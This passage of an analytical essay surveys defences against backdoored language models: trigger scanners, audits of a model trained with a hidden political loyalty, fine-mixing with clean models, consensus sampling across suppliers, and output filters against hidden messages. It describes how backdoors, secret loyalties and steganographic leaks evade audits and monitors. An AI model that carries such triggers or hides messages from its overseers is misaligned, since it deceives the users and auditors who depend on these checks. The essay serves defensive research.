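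Like self-guarding schemes, the 1% bound also depends on an honest initial phase. The company has to measure the normal mismatch rates while it knows the server is clean, and measure them again if the model, the hardware or the kind of prompts changes.

Neither method detects a backdoor in the weights. The second server runs the same weights with the same seed, so it reproduces any planted behaviour. The check passes because the server being checked ran the model correctly, just as a Dual EC program passes a comparison with NIST's standard. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude the case of a model that gives away its own weights, because they count that as intended behaviour.

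### Searching for a planted trigger

Language models have no specification to check them against, so auditors look for traces that a backdoor leaves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for language models that behave normally until a trigger phrase appears. The scanner needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the attacker's training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one before a few ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answer unusually predictable and very different from the normal one, and the model processes the trigger almost separately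 from the question. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either absent from the list of recurring strings or not ranked in the top ten.

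These are good results for a difficult problem, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The rate matters because backdoors are probably rare outside the laboratory. In the language-model test sets described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half of the models contain a backdoor. If only one model in 1,000 contained a backdoor, a scanner that found 88% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 models, about ten of them false.

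The last step also used a different test for each kind of harm, one for fixed sentences and one for insecure code. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to try many such tests.

A backdoored language model often responds to part of its trigger or to a corrupted version of it, which helps the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with backdoors in ordinary software, which should respond only to the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester gets no such hints from a backdoor that requires a random 128-bit trigger or a valid signature.

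Triggers based on a subject are also harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself, but it suggests that some backdoored models rarely generate text that shows what triggers them.

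Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a similar case without looking inside the model. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, and almost never for other politicians or for users without such views.

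Auditors then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses per attempt. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name had no success, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. With the name, the best method worked 17% of the time on one model, and many attempts still failed completely. Thirty failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of up to about 10%, but without the name, every method failed on every model.

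An automated auditor called Petri did no better without the politician's name. When it knew both the politician and the kind of user, reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of the smallest model before anyone had trained that model to be loyal. An auditor who hadn't tested a clean model for comparison could easily have mistaken such answers for evidence of loyalty training.

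Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. A language model could pick out poisoned examples by rating how concerning samples of the data were, though it became less precise when poisoned examples were a small share of the data. A supplier can run this check, but most customers can't because they never receive the data.

Knowing the harmful behaviour may help an auditor work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead describes a way to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method can often pick out one of the trigger's tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It stops working if the attacker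 knows which statistic the auditor uses, a weakness that universal watchdogs don't have.

### A trusted model or clean data

For a company that can't afford a separate verification system, Rinberg and colleagues suggest checking the server against a copy of the code from before the intruder arrived, which is close to self-guarding. This protects how the model is served. To repair the model itself, a customer needs trusted weights or trusted examples.

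Fine-mixing combines a suspect model with a clean one. In the version that *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses for comparison, the defender keeps a random half of the suspect model's weights, replaces the other half with the clean model's, and trains the mixture on clean examples. The defender doesn't need to know which weights carry the backdoor. The suspect model's weights provide skills that the clean model lacks, and the extra training repairs some of the damage from mixing.

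*BackFlush* (2026) describes related methods that merge several models or train the suspect model to imitate a clean one. It argues that all of them need a clean reference model, and that the merging methods need one with a compatible architecture. Unlike self-guarding schemes, which have security proofs, these methods also do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

The right reference may also be impossible to get. *MBTSAD* (2025) gives the example of a supplier who starts from a public model and then removes some of its weights or changes its structure, so that the public weights no longer fit the supplied model. The paper's defence instead uses a small set of clean examples for the customer's task. These are much easier to find than clean weights, but further training on them can leave a backdoor in place, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved for specially built networks. Bullwinkel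 and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors and one made them harder to detect.

A customer whose clean model is good enough for the job should use it, so these methods are worthwhile only if the suspect model can do something the clean one can't.

### Several models from different suppliers

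A customer who doesn't know which supplier to trust could buy from several. Suppose the IRS has three models, one from Eve and two from honest suppliers, and follows the majority. Suppose each honest model wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent returns, independently of the other. Eve's clients would always succeed if the IRS used only her model. With all three, they succeed only if at least one honest model makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time.

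Voting doesn't work for long texts, because two honest models almost never write exactly the same answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the vote with a comparison of probabilities. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, has it write a response, and asks every model how likely it would have been to write the same thing. It then accepts the response with probability

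(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

With three models and s = 2, the algorithm has an 83% chance of accepting a response to which the models give probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%. If one model gives a response a probability of 90% and the other two give it 0.01% each, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. After a rejection, the algorithm tries a new response. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

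In any round, the chance of generating a particular response is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. This proves that the chance of an unsafe answer in R rounds is at most R times the safe models' average risk. The bound holds for any set of responses, so nobody has to define "unsafe".

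A backdoor gets past this defence only if it is in more than k − s of the models, which here means at least two out of three. This may be easier for an attacker than it seems, because suppliers often train on the same public web pages. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

The method also limits hidden messages, since the unsafe models can influence a response by at most log₂(R + 1) bits. Leaks add up over repeated use. With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits per response, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 56 responses.

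Kalai and colleagues compare their approach with replicated computer servers, which keep working when some of them fail. They also draw a lesson from Dual EC, which they say looked like the most elegant option when NIST adopted it. A lone "genius" model could likewise be the malicious one, they argue, so a user should be willing to give up answers that only one model would produce. The method also resembles a robust combiner, such as one that joins keys by XOR, which needs only one honest supplier. With their method, one safe model is enough to limit the risk, but the other models can then stop the algorithm from ever answering. To guarantee both safety and answers, most of the models must be safe and their likely responses must overlap.

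That overlap is the main obstacle. If two of the three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which falls below 1% at 44 rounds. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially as responses get longer, so the method suits short answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision, much better than essays.

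Their image experiment avoided this problem. One of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture, and the other two drew from the same honest model, so those two overlapped completely. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It returned no picture 37% of the time with R = 1, but always returned one with R = 4. Kalai and colleagues present this as a sanity check. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with models from competing companies.

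*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for declining too often and for weakening when an attacker manipulates the unsafe models. Manipulation can make safe answers rarer, but it can't raise the risk above Kalai and colleagues' bound, which holds whatever the unsafe models do. The paper's own version always gives an answer, choosing among the rejected responses if necessary. Its proof treats the extra risk from using a rejected response as negligible, which requires enough overlap that the algorithm rarely has to use one. Long texts would often lack that overlap.

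### Filtering what the model writes

A company could also place a filter between the model and its readers, much as Alice's employer places a reverse firewall on her line. The filter might reject text that contains long strings of numbers, or text to which another language model assigns a low probability. Rinberg and colleagues consider both checks useful as a first defence but easy for a capable attacker to evade. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide messages in ordinary-looking text or images so that no efficient inspection of the output can reveal them.

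Rewriting the text is closer to what a reverse firewall does. A trusted model could paraphrase each answer, replacing the original wording with fresh wording. Kalai and colleagues note that paraphrasing often destroys hidden messages, though some methods of hiding them survive it. They also cite work showing that a message can be part of the text's meaning, so that no filter, however much computing power it has, can remove the message without changing what the text says.

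For example, if a user asks for three of the five main causes of a war, the model can choose them in ten ways, so its choice can carry about three bits. A filter can shuffle the list and reword every item without changing which causes the model chose. To remove those bits, the filter would have to choose the causes itself, and the user would then get the filter's answer instead of the model's. Reverse firewalls face the same limit with commitment schemes.

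A false answer is no easier to filter out than a hidden message. Eve's model outputs only "approve" or "flag", so a filter has no wording to change, and to correct the wrong approvals it would have to identify the fraudulent returns itself.
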